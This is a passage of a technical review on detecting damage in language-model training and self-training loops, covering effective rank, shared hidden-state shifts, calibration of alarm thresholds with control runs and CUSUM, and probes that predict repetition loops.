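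The weaker directions still matter after this compression. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of the hidden states, accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 84% to 23% in Pythia-1B and from 97% to 16% in the OLMo-2 model. Removing the strongest directions instead had little effect.

Effective rank cannot distinguish strengthening one direction from losing others. For example, if ten directions each have a variance of 1 and one grows to 4.8, the effective rank falls from 10 to 8. It also falls to 8 if two directions vanish instead. The total variance separates the two cases, because it rises from 10 to 13.8 in the first and falls to 8 in the second.

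Later stages of training can raise or lower rank. In Tülu 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and again during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. It then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

Whether that last fall was damage depends on how many attempts the model gets. On a set of competition math problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved more than its predecessor with 16 attempts per problem but fewer with 256. For example, suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. It will solve about 56% of problems within 16 attempts and nearly all within 256. Another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so it is ahead at 16 attempts and far behind at 256. Someone who wants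 one good answer would prefer the second model. But a self-training loop that samples many solutions and trains on the correct ones needs the rare successes, so the same narrowing could hurt its next generation.

Higher rank does not guarantee a healthy model either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on one set of conversations. The later checkpoints had higher rank and learned those conversations better, but did worse on a different set. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, so rank may accompany these changes without causing them.

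### Collapse at the start of training

A much more extreme narrowing occurs in the first steps of pretraining. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, had Pythia models of four sizes generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions, then measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states at those eight positions. The average rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 before training to above 0.9 within a few steps. In the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

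The models worked poorly during this period. Many of Pythia's outputs were a single token repeated, often a line break. Since each model's output was fed back in as input, some of the similarity must have come from the repetitive text rather than the network. But the collapse was temporary. In small transformers trained on sums, Gopalani and Hu could shorten it by strengthening the model's attention to the relevant inputs, and prolong it by weakening that attention. The collapse therefore seems to be a sign that the network has not yet learned which inputs to attend to.

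This matters mainly for self-training loops that restart from random weights. Every generation of such a loop would pass through the early collapse, so an operator should compare generations at the same training step.

### The 108-model study

Training settings can change rank without a matching change in performance. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small OLMo-style models with 4 to 75 million parameters, varying the amount of data, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. They computed the effective rank of each model's output matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for each token.

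The best models often had high rank, but models with similar loss could differ widely in rank. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, rank varied from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. Larger batches consistently raised rank without reliably improving the model. Lower weight decay reduced rank, with mixed effects on performance. Rank did not reliably predict loss on new kinds of text or results after fine-tuning. Ordinary held-out loss was a better guide to performance on new kinds of text.

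Kulkarni and colleagues also re-examined Pythia-14M, which gets worse late in training as the rank of its output matrix drops sharply. Earlier researchers had blamed the low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo-style model with almost the same design, and neither its rank nor its performance collapsed. Another version, trained on less data with smaller batches, ended with much lower rank but did not get worse. Its rank had declined gradually, which suggests that an abrupt drop may be more worrying than a low value, though this is a conjecture from very few runs.

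Several of the smallest models predicted text well despite extremely low rank, but deteriorated badly when the team quantised them, storing their weights at lower precision to save memory. Testing only the full-precision models would have missed this weakness.

These results concern a weight matrix, not hidden states on an anchor set. The team found that the rank of the last layer's hidden states had little relation to the rank of the output matrix and hardly varied between training settings. A measure that varies so little is less likely to raise false alarms, but it cannot explain why some of the models were better than others.

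### A failure that centred rank could miss

A model can also fail badly without its hidden states spreading out or narrowing. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to each of several thousand driving situations. On 600 new situations, the model gave its highest score to the best response 99.5% of the time. But when it had to write a response, it almost always repeated "textt", a token it was very unlikely to produce before training. This token received 89% of the probability that training took away from other tokens.

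The cause was a shift that nearly all the hidden states shared. At each position t in a response, the team subtracted the original model's final hidden state from the trained model's and split the difference into two parts:

h_t − h_t(original) = b + r_t.

Here b is the average shift over all positions and responses, and r_t is what remains at position t. A response's score is its average log-probability per token, and the training loss depends only on differences between scores. The shared shift b lowered the scores of good and bad responses by about 65 units each but changed the gap between them by only about 0.2, so the loss barely penalized it.

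Centring removes a shared shift exactly. Suppose the hidden states vary equally in 100 directions, with a variance of 1 in each and a mean of zero. Now add a vector of length 10, about the typical distance of a hidden state from the centre, to every one of them:

| Measure | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, centred | 100 | 100 |
| Participation ratio, uncentred | 100 | 3.9 |
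| Average cosine, uncentred | 0 | 0.5 |
| Movement of the mean, relative to the cloud's radius | – | 1.0 |

The centred effective rank also stays at 100. The real shift was close to uniform. In the six runs the team checked, the shift for a typical response had a cosine above 0.97 with the average shift. In the example, turning each response's shift that far from the average would add only about 6% to the total variance. Centred rank could still fall because of changes in r_t. The team does not report effective rank, so we don't know how it behaved in these runs.

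The evidence that the shared shift caused the failure is strong. Adding b to the original model's hidden states made it produce the same repetition, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the token scores reduced degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. The failure also occurred in 14 of 17 base models. The two main settings each had three seeds, all of which collapsed onto the same token, but most other settings had only one seed.

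Measuring how far the mean moves would detect the shift but would also raise false alarms. A model trained only on good responses had a shift of length 56 without collapsing onto any token. On a second dataset, a run that collapsed had a shift of length 84. A run on that dataset with another training method, SimPO, had a longer shift (114) and did not collapse onto one token, though its writing got worse in other ways.

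The direction of the shift is more informative, because it determines which tokens gain. If the original model's most likely token leads a rare one by 20 units, a shift that adds 15 to the rare token still leaves it about 150 times less likely, while a shift that adds 25 makes it about 150 times more likely. The shift can therefore grow for a long time before the output changes noticeably. In seven of nine models with frequent snapshots, the token that eventually took over was already among the eight that the shift raised most, up to 1,200 training steps in advance. However, *ECHO* found this in completed runs, where the token to look for was already known, and gives no false-alarm rate.

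A simple output check would also have caught the driving failure, because the log-probability of the good responses fell by about 11 units per token, making each token roughly 60,000 times less likely on average. The experiment also used fixed training data rather than the model's own outputs. Developers do repeat this kind of training on fresh responses from the model, and a shared shift might build up over those rounds, but the study did not test that.

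### Better scores, harder learning

Lower rank could also leave current abilities intact but make new ones harder to learn. Liu and colleagues report this pattern for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they fine-tuned in four stages. After each stage, they gave a copy of the model a small, fixed amount of training on an unfamiliar task and recorded its score. The last row shows the effect of a short return to general instructions.

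| Checkpoint | Target score | Effective rank ÷ d | Output entropy | New-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.2 | 0.74 | 4.34 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 4.12 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 3.88 | 66.8 |
| Code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 3.74 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 70.1 | 0.58 | 3.21 | 60.7 |
| Refresh | – | 0.64 | 3.67 | 65.2 |

Taken at face value, the table shows damage that an operator watching only the target score would miss. Rank and the new-task score fall together through the four stages, and both partly recover after the refresh. Their correlation over the six checkpoints is 0.99. Output entropy also has a 0.99 correlation with the new-task score, so measuring the hidden states has no visible advantage over measuring the outputs.

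The figures are open to doubt. Liu and colleagues write that the target score improves "monotonically", but it dips after the code stage. They also describe the target as performance on whatever the model has just learned, so 54.2 and 70.1 may come from different tests. An effective rank of 0.74 would mean that the model used about 1,140 of its 1,536 dimensions. That would be a surprisingly even spectrum, since a decay exponent of 1 would give an effective rank of about 0.15.

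Liu and colleagues promise three seeds for their core one-billion-parameter runs, but this table has no error bars. Parts of the text also read like a study plan, with columns for the "evidence needed" and the "expected interpretation" of each check. They present the figures as results and don't label them as placeholders, but the figures are too uncertain to establish that falling rank predicts slower learning. The question needs an independent replication with published measurements.

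### Telling compression from damage

The first test is to compare the self-training loop with a matched control. If normalised rank falls from 0.70 to 0.60 in the loop and from 0.70 to 0.62 in the control, only the 0.02 difference could be due to self-training, and several seeds are needed to tell whether that difference exceeds chance. The control must use the same batch size, weight decay and learning rate, because Kulkarni and colleagues found that such settings can strongly affect rank. It should also use the same kind of training. For a loop that rewards majority votes, the right control is reinforcement learning on true answers, which may well lower rank by itself.

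Liu and colleagues propose two further controls for the measurement itself. One attaches adapters (small sets of extra weights) that do nothing useful, and the other shuffles the labels. If a supposed sign of damage also appears with useless adapters, it is probably an artefact.

Tests of abilities that the loop does not train show whether the model has already lost something. Any losses should be compared with those in the control. Average accuracy is not enough, so a good set of tests would also include rare kinds of text, success over many attempts, a quantised copy of the model and samples of free writing, where the failures described above appeared. The tests are worth repeating a few generations later, because perplexity recovered after the entropy alarm in Zhang's GPT-2 run with 10% real data.

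The remaining test is how well the model learns something new. An operator can give each checkpoint and its control the same small amount of training on an unfamiliar task, then compare how much they improve. The amount has to be small because a slower learner may catch up with enough data. In a simple linear model, Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the variance along the direction the new task depends on, so if that variance falls to a quarter, the model needs four times as many examples. Each checkpoint should also get its own best learning rate, since a rate that suits one may be too high or low for another.

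This test takes substantial resources, but neither rank nor the share of inactive units can replace it. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, some critics kept improving with more than three quarters of their units inactive. If rank falls further than in the control but the model matches the control on unrelated tasks and on new learning, the fall is probably harmless compression. If only new learning suffers, current scores will still look healthy, but later generations of the loop may have more trouble learning anything new.

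## How can an alarm threshold be set?

A team can set an alarm threshold by recording a signal in healthy runs and choosing a limit that few of them cross. The statistics behind each step are standard. Researchers have tried frozen test sets, matched controls and simple fixed limits in self-training loops, but no published study appears to have set a limit from repeated healthy runs of such a loop or applied a cumulative sum to one.

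### Step 1: fix the measurement before the run

Before the loop starts, the team writes down the signal and its exact formula, the layer, the token positions, the anchor set and the measurement schedule. The formula matters because the eigenvalue and singular-value versions of effective rank can react very differently to the same change.

Leaving these choices until later makes a false alarm very likely. Five layers, four measures and two directions of change give 40 possible alarms. If each has a 5% chance of sounding in a healthy run, and they are independent, at least one will sound in 87% of healthy runs. A team can still watch several layers if it combines them into one alarm and sets the limit for the combination. In *TrainSDC* (2026), a detector for hardware errors during training merges the decisions from all monitored layers into one alarm per training step.

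The alarm should normally respond to rises as well as falls in the measure it tracks. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small image encoders that abruptly lost part of what they had learned while their effective rank rose, so an alarm set only for falling rank would have missed the loss.

If the signal comes from generated text, the team has to keep more settings fixed. Gu and colleagues used the same prompts, sampling settings, random seeds and sentence encoder at every checkpoint. The team should also choose its output checks now, such as entropy and held-out loss, and set their limits by the same method. Otherwise it can't tell later whether the internal signal gave any warning beyond what those checks gave.

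### Step 2: estimate the measurement noise

An anchor set is a sample, and a different sample of similar texts would give a slightly different reading. For the log-determinant of text embeddings, Gu and colleagues prove a formula for the size of this error. When the sample is a small part of everything the model writes, the margin is

± z σ / √n,

where n is the number of texts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To find σ, take each embedding x, compute xᵀC⁻¹x, where C is the covariance matrix, and take the standard deviation of the results. The quantity xᵀC⁻¹x is the embedding's squared distance from the centre after rescaling every direction to a variance of 1.

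If the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution in m dimensions, σ² is 2m, so with 384 dimensions σ is √768, or about 27.7. With 2,000 texts, the margin is 1.96 × 27.7 / √2,000, or about ±1.2. Reducing the margin to ±0.5 would take about 11,800 texts. Real embeddings are not exactly Gaussian, so a team should estimate σ from its own data.

The margin describes the scatter between samples, not the distance from the true value. The formula assumes far more texts than dimensions, but 2,000 texts is only about five times the 384 dimensions. For Gaussian data of this size, the measured log-determinant is on average about 40 too low, which is much more than the margin. If the number of texts stays the same, this bias is the same at every checkpoint and cancels when the team compares them, but it would not cancel if one checkpoint had 2,000 texts and the next had 1,500.

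The formula also assumes that the texts are independent, but Gu and colleagues used a bank of fewer than about 200 prompts and collected several answers to each. Ten answers to one request for a poem about the sea resemble each other more than answers to ten different requests, so the tenth answer adds less information than a new prompt would. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) cites in arguing that analysts of language-model tests should work with one combined result per item. With a answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, the variance grows by a factor of

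1 + ρ(a − 1).

For 200 prompts with ten answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The 2,000 answers then give the same precision as about 364 independent ones, and the margin widens from ±1.2 to ±2.8. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a correction of similar size for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that share a passage made the standard error about three times as large, as if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions.

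There is no comparably simple formula for the margin of error in effective rank, but the team can estimate it by resampling. The team splits the anchor texts into ten groups, keeping all tokens from a passage together, and calculates the fall in rank ten times, leaving out a different group each time. This suits rank better than the usual method, the bootstrap, which draws texts at random with replacement, because repeated texts add no new directions and so lower the measured rank. Suppose the ten results average 6.0%, and their squared differences from that average add up to 0.30. The standard error is √(9/10 × 0.30), or about 0.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 1.2 points.

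Both checkpoints should be measured on the same texts, and any group of texts left out for one should be left out for the other. Miller recommends such paired comparisons for test scores because much of the noise cancels. If the measurements at two checkpoints have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts the standard error of their difference by 68%.

### Step 3: run healthy controls

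Step 2 measures how much the reading depends on the choice of texts. Readings from two healthy runs can differ by far more, because the runs use different random seeds and training data. Measuring that variation requires repeated healthy runs.

The alarm should compare the self-trained model with a matched control, trained on fresh human text, at the same generation, rather than with the starting model. The perplexity of Gupte and colleagues' Pythia control rose by more than a quarter, so an alarm set at 20% above the starting value would have gone off in a healthy run.

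The threshold also has to account for the number of checks in the run. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 50 independent checks have about a 39% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Keeping the chance for the whole run at 5% would require about 0.1% per check. Successive checkpoints resemble each other, so the real figure is usually below 39%, but estimating how far below requires data.

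Taking the worst value from each run solves this problem, because that value reflects all the checks and any correlation between them. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to monitors that read a language model's internal states as it writes. The threshold is the lowest one that keeps the share of healthy responses with any alarm within a budget, such as 5%, and it then stays fixed for new responses.

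For a self-training loop, the calculation could go as follows:

1. At each generation, subtract the average of the other controls from each control's reading, and divide by their standard deviation.
2. Record the largest departure in each control's whole run.
3. Set the limit at the largest of these values.

Leaving each control out of its own average matters most when there are few controls. With four controls, each one is typically 23% closer to the average of all four than a new run would be, so a limit based on those distances would be too tight.

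With 19 healthy control runs, a new healthy run is about equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has about a 1 in 20 chance of being the most extreme. Nineteen controls therefore support a false-alarm rate no lower than about 5%, and a rate of 1% would take 99. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 controls that the team might have drawn. A set that happens to vary unusually little gives a limit that is too tight. There is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 5%, the team would need 59 healthy runs.

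The controls must also be separate runs. For *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a collection of training runs for testing forecasts. When they divided it into training and test sets, they put runs that had branched from one another in the same set, because such runs share part of their history. For the same reason, ten branches from generation 8 of one control provide little information about how healthy runs differ before generation 8.

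Control runs on human text show only how far ordinary training moves the signal. Self-training may move it further without doing harm, and the alarm would then go off even though nothing was wrong. This may have happened with the entropy alarm in Zhang's GPT-2 run with 10% real data. The best calibration runs are therefore self-training loops that later proved healthy on thorough tests, including tests of rare content. Until a team has some, the false-alarm rate it estimates from human-text controls is probably too low.

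### Step 4: choose how departures trigger the alarm

The simplest alarm sounds when one reading crosses a limit. Another waits for several breaches in a row. A third, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up small departures until their total is large:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k).

Here yₜ is the shortfall at check t, in standard deviations of the healthy runs, and k is an allowance for ordinary noise. The sum returns to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long good period cannot hide a later decline. A second sum with the sign of y reversed detects rises. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets k at half the shift that the operator wants to detect quickly. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5, and the chapter's rule is to raise the alarm when C exceeds 5.

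Suppose effective rank has a standard deviation of 2 across healthy runs at every generation, and a self-training loop gives the readings below.

| Generation | Average rank of controls | Rank in the loop | Shortfall, y | CUSUM, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 98.2 | 99.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 96.8 | 94.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
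| 6 | 96.6 | 93.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 96.4 | 93.8 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 96.2 | 92.4 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 96.0 | 91.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| 11 | 95.8 | 91.0 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 95.8 | 89.4 | 3.2 | 12.7 |

An alarm with a single limit of 3 standard deviations goes off at generation 12. An alarm that requires three consecutive shortfalls above 1.5 standard deviations goes off at generation 10. A CUSUM alarm with a threshold of 5 goes off at generation 8, when the loop's rank is only 4% below that of the controls.

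These alarms have different false-alarm rates, however. If the noise were independent and bell-shaped, the single limit would sound in about 1.6% of healthy runs of this length, and the three-in-a-row alarm in about 0.3%. Lowering the three-in-a-row limit from 1.5 to 1.2 raises its false-alarm rate to about 1.4%, and it then sounds at generation 8 too. The CUSUM's rate is about 1%, so its lead over the single limit does not come from a looser setting.

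The best choice depends on how the damage develops. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the textbook's single limit takes 44 checks on average to trigger an alarm, while the CUSUM takes 10. After a shift of three standard deviations, the single limit is slightly faster, at 2.0 checks against 2.6. In a loop of ten generations with one check each, even the CUSUM would often miss a one-standard-deviation shift, which is a good reason to measure several times within each generation.

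Requiring consecutive breaches keeps a single bad reading from setting off the alarm, but it delays the alarm until the last required breach and may be so strict that the alarm never sounds. Mullett's own detector required three measures to be extreme for three windows in a row, and it never sounded in healthy or failing cases. Smoothing also delays the alarm. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a monitor of long conversations averaged over 20 turns and discarded its first 20 averages, so it could not sound before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34.

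Published CUSUM limits do not apply to training runs. The textbook's settings give an average of one false alarm per 465 checks, but only if readings are independent. A healthy training run that is slightly below average at one checkpoint will probably be below average at the next. If healthy runs differed only by permanent offsets, about 16% would be at least one standard deviation below average. Each of these would add at least 0.5 to the sum at every check, and all would have triggered a false alarm by the eleventh. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026), which applies a similar sum to text as a model writes it, concludes that the false-alarm rate has to be measured. With 19 controls, the team can calculate the CUSUM for each and use the highest peak as the limit.

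### Step 5: weigh costs and base rates

The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs in which the alarm sounds. An operator who hears an alarm needs to know something else, namely how likely it is to be real, and this depends on how often runs fail. Suppose that 10% of runs fail, and that the alarm sounds in 80% of failing runs and 5% of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
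|---|---|---|
| 100 failing runs | 80 | 20 |
| 900 healthy runs | 45 | 855 |

Of the 125 alarms, 80 (64%) are real. If only 2% of runs fail, the same alarm produces 16 real alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 25% are real.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much a real alarm saves and how much a false one costs. With a 10% failure rate, there are 80 real alarms for every 45 false ones, so the alarm is worth using if a real alarm saves at least 0.56 times what a false one costs. With a 2% failure rate, a real alarm has to save about three times what a false one costs.

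The same calculation can guide the choice of limit. If a stricter limit detects 60% of failures with 1% false alarms, then at the 10% failure rate it gives 60 real alarms and 9 false ones, so 87% of its alarms are real. The looser limit adds 20 real alarms and 36 false ones, which is worthwhile only if B is more than 1.8 times F. Where a missed failure would be very harmful, De Negri and colleagues suggest setting the share of missed failures first and accepting the false-alarm rate that results.

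An alarm can trigger a follow-up test instead of stopping the run. The test could be a set of problems with known answers or a close reading of sampled text. Suppose there are 80 real alarms and 45 false ones. If the test confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 10% of the false ones, 72 real alarms and 4.5 false ones remain, so 94% of the confirmed alarms are real. Runs are then rarely stopped by mistake, because most false alarms lead only to the follow-up test.

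The detection rate is usually the least certain number in this calculation, because estimating it requires failed runs. A team could produce some deliberately by removing all human text from the loop, though these failures may be easier to detect than accidental ones. If the alarm sounds in 8 of 10 failed runs, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 44% to 97%. If 10% of runs fail and the alarm sounds in 5% of healthy runs, that interval means that anywhere from about 50% to 68% of alarms could be real.

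### Why "half the starting value" does not transfer

An alarm threshold set at a fixed fraction of the starting value doesn't account for how much healthy runs change. If healthy runs of one model stay within 2% of their starting rank, a threshold at half that rank would miss a great deal of damage. Healthy runs of another model might lose most of their rank, as Bu and colleagues' HalfCheetah critics did without diverging, and the same threshold would then cause false alarms in all of them.

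For some signals, half the starting value is not a meaningful threshold. If a log-determinant starts at −6, half of it is −3, which corresponds to a larger cloud of representations. Entropy has a natural zero, but its starting value depends on the text. A model processing predictable code starts with much lower entropy than one processing fiction, so a drop by half does not mean the same thing for both.

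Expressing the limit in standard deviations removes only some of these differences. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a CUSUM to monitor a model's reasoning as it solves mathematics problems. With the same scoring weights and CUSUM formula, a false-alarm rate near 5% required a limit of 11.4 on one set of problems and 47.7 on another.

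Changing the model causes the same difficulty. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* reports applying alarms developed on GPT-4o-mini, unchanged, to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A simple threshold relative to a baseline gave false alarms in 6 of 12 stable conversations with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma. A CUSUM alarm caught only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A team can reuse the procedure for a new model, but it has to recalculate the threshold.

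### What to do with too few healthy runs

Few teams can afford 19 controls for a large model. With five, the largest healthy value gives a false-alarm rate of about one in six. A team can get a lower rate by assuming that the worst values follow a bell curve. The limit is then

average + t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where s is the standard deviation of the n worst values and t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s. Suppose five controls have worst falls of 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%. Their average is 10% and s is 1.58. For a 5% false-alarm rate, t is 2.13, which gives a limit of 13.7%. For a 1% rate, t is 3.75 and the limit is 16.5%. Five values can't confirm that the curve has the right shape, so the 1% figure in particular is mostly an assumption.

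Treating an estimated standard deviation as exact would make the limit too tight. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* shows that even 100 healthy readings leave substantial uncertainty. In its example, with a moving average weighted toward recent readings, the limit had to widen from 2.94 to 3.38 standard deviations for 90% certainty that false alarms would be as rare as intended.

Another option is to calibrate the alarm during the run. *TrainSDC* uses 100 fault-free training steps at the start to set a minimum limit. It combines this with a limit based on the last 64 accepted readings, which follows normal changes during training. The minimum stops an unusually quiet period from making the detector too sensitive.

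A moving limit works well for hardware errors, which are sudden, but a slow collapse would gradually lower the limit too. Suppose the alarm sounds when rank is 3% below the average of the previous five checks, and rank falls by 0.5% at every check. Each reading is about 1.5% below that average, so the alarm never sounds, even though rank has fallen by 26% after 60 checks. A team that uses a moving limit should therefore add a fixed one relative to the reference model. It should also test the early part of the run for damage before using it as a baseline. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, one kind of collapse began during the period that a later analysis used as its reference.

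One or two controls are too few to calculate a credible false-alarm rate. The team can still plot the self-training loop against them and run more tests if there is an unusual gap, but a gap should not stop runs automatically. The team can add each later run that passes thorough tests to the healthy set if the model, data mix and training settings have not changed.

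## Do warning signals hold up in tests, and does acting on them help?

Warning signals have held up only partly in tests that fix the false-alarm rate in advance. The best alarm based on ordinary training logs missed most failures. Alarms based on hidden states did better, but they predicted repetition within a single response, not damage over generations of training. Acting early can help, but in the one self-training experiment that compared the two, using less synthetic data worked at least as well as following a warning signal.

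### Alarms based on training logs

Zhao and colleagues tested how well alarms can catch failing runs using only the curves that training software already records, such as loss, reward and gradient size, none of which describes hidden states. The test, part of a benchmark called TEA LEAVES, used 100 runs that had failed through a jump in loss, a collapse in reward, a runaway KL divergence or a numerical error. They matched each failed run with two healthy runs from the same source.

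Each monitor checked a run at up to four points, using only the data logged by then, and could raise one alarm. The team set the thresholds on runs from other sources, allowing one false alarm per five healthy runs. The table's last two columns show the compute saved or lost by stopping a run at the alarm, as a share of one run's full budget.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Saved per failing run | Lost per healthy run |
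|---|---|---|---|
| Spike in loss | 17% | 4% | 12% |
| Rule based on gradient size | 30% | 11% | 16% |
| Best language model reading the log | 36% | 7% | 15% |
| Boosted trees | 41% | 20% | 17% |

The loss-spike rule was no better than chance, since an alarm that sounded at random in a fifth of all runs would detect up to a fifth of the failures. Boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision rules, did best, with a 95% interval of 32% to 51%. A limit on KL divergence caught 51%, but the team left it out of the ranking because they had used a KL criterion to define 38 of the failures.

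Even with the best alarm, stopping runs when it sounded would have wasted more compute than it saved in this collection. It would have saved the compute of 20 full runs on the 100 failing runs, but lost the compute of 34 on the 200 healthy ones. The savings and losses would balance only if about 46% of runs failed. Nearly half of Bu and colleagues' runs failed, which may help explain why their rule for stopping critics did save compute.

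The trees raised their false alarms close to the first check, with about 83% of the budget left. Half of their correct alarms came at least 60% of the budget before the failure. They may therefore have detected types of run that tend to fail, more than faults developing at the time. Signs of failure were clearer closer to the failure. Given only the stretch of log that ended 2% of the budget before the failure, the best language models ranked a failing run above a healthy one about 73% of the time. This fell to between 61% and 67% when the log ended 10% of the budget before the failure.

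An internal signal would have to beat 41% on the same runs, at the same false-alarm rate, to justify the extra work of measuring it. That comparison requires saved checkpoints as well as logs. The 41% figure is only a rough guide to self-training loops, where damage can build up slowly without a jump in any logged curve.

Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, tested whether measurements from inside the training process improve forecasts based on loss and accuracy curves. They trained 23,788 small image classifiers for up to 15 epochs and forecast the outcomes from the first five. Adding the growth of the weights and the consistency of the gradients improved the forecasts in every setting, but it raised AUC, the ranking score that Bu and colleagues also used, by only 0.002 to 0.021. In the one setting where they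 ranked the individual signals, the share of inactive units in the next-to-last layer was near the bottom, though they measured it only once per run. Their runs failed because of settings such as the learning rate, and they did not fix a false-alarm rate, so the study shows only that internal signals can add a little information.

### Probes that predict repetition

De Negri and colleagues ran the most thorough test of an internal signal at a fixed false-alarm rate, using their PREWARN protocol. They studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until its response reaches the length limit. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters (Apertus, Llama and Mistral) answered 3,630 prompts ten times each. Another language model marked where each loop began, and people reviewed its labels in the test sets.

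The alarm was a probe, a simple classifier that gives every token a score:

score = σ(w · LN(h) + b).

Here h is the token's hidden state at one layer, LN rescales it to a standard size, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w, the constant b and a few numbers in the rescaling step so that the score is high from 256 tokens before a loop begins. The alarm sounds at the first token whose score reaches the threshold. The team allowed false alarms in at most 5% of healthy responses and also tested a 1% limit.

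The table shows the share of loops in which the first alarm came before the loop, counting only loops in which an alarm sounded. The probes sounded in nearly all loops at the 5% limit, but the random alarms sounded in only about a third.

| Model | Random alarms, 5% | Best check of the output, 5% | Probe, 5% | Probe, 1% | Probe, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 25% | 30% | 66% | 43% | 46% |
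| Llama | 34% | 36% | 59% | 18% | 20% |
| Mistral | 17% | 20% | 26% | 8% | 12% |

At the 5% limit, the probes raised alarms before most loops in Apertus and Llama, typically 172 and 137 tokens ahead, respectively. In Mistral, the typical alarm came 108 tokens after the loop had started. The output checks, which measured repetition in the text so far or the model's confidence in its next token, detected loops well but rarely predicted them. So in two of the three models, the hidden states contained a warning that these checks missed.

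The last column covers programming and medical prompts from sources that the team had kept out of training. The probes warned much less often on these prompts, but much of the drop may come from a threshold that was too strict for them rather than from a failure to generalise. The probes gave false alarms on only about 0.3% of healthy responses, far below the intended 5%, and the results are close to those for familiar prompts at the 1% limit. Resetting the threshold using healthy responses to the new prompts might recover some of the warnings, but it would also produce more false alarms.

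A more elaborate probe, which also adjusts a copy of the layers below it, did better on unfamiliar prompts. It warned before nearly all of the 24 Apertus loops and just over half of the Llama loops. But it has to process the text again, through the adjusted layers, whereas the simple probe uses hidden states the model already computes.

Some of the probes' success may come from response length. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could do fairly well by tracking how long the response has run.

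Building a similar probe for self-training damage would be much harder. The Apertus probe learned from 567 marked loops, and the other two from more than 1,400 each. Each of those examples took one response to produce, whereas an example of a failed self-training loop takes several rounds of training. Computing effective rank and drift, by contrast, requires no failed examples.

### Why a near-perfect score can come too late

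A monitor can have a near-perfect detection score without giving a warning. To compute AUC for a whole response, analysts usually take the highest token score, wherever it occurs. Suppose a loop begins at token 1,000. One monitor's score first reaches its peak of 0.9 at token 800, and another's first reaches the same peak at token 3,000. If no healthy response scores above 0.5, both monitors have a perfect AUC of 1, but only the first gave a warning before the loop began.

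De Negri and colleagues include a rule that flags only the final token of a response that has reached the length limit. Because every loop runs to that limit and few healthy responses do, the rule's AUC is at least 0.998 in all three models. But its typical alarm comes about 3,000 tokens or more after the loop has begun.

They also altered the scores of three Apertus probes in two ways that left the AUC unchanged. In one version, they shuffled the token scores within each response, which moved many high scores to the beginning. In the other, they kept only the highest score and set the rest to the minimum. The first version warned before 95% to 96% of loops and the second before 1% to 2%, despite having the same AUC. Neither would be a usable monitor.

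At one layer of Apertus, the probe with the highest validation AUC flagged less than a third as many of the 256 tokens before a loop as the more elaborate probe did. The measure a team uses therefore affects which monitor it would choose.

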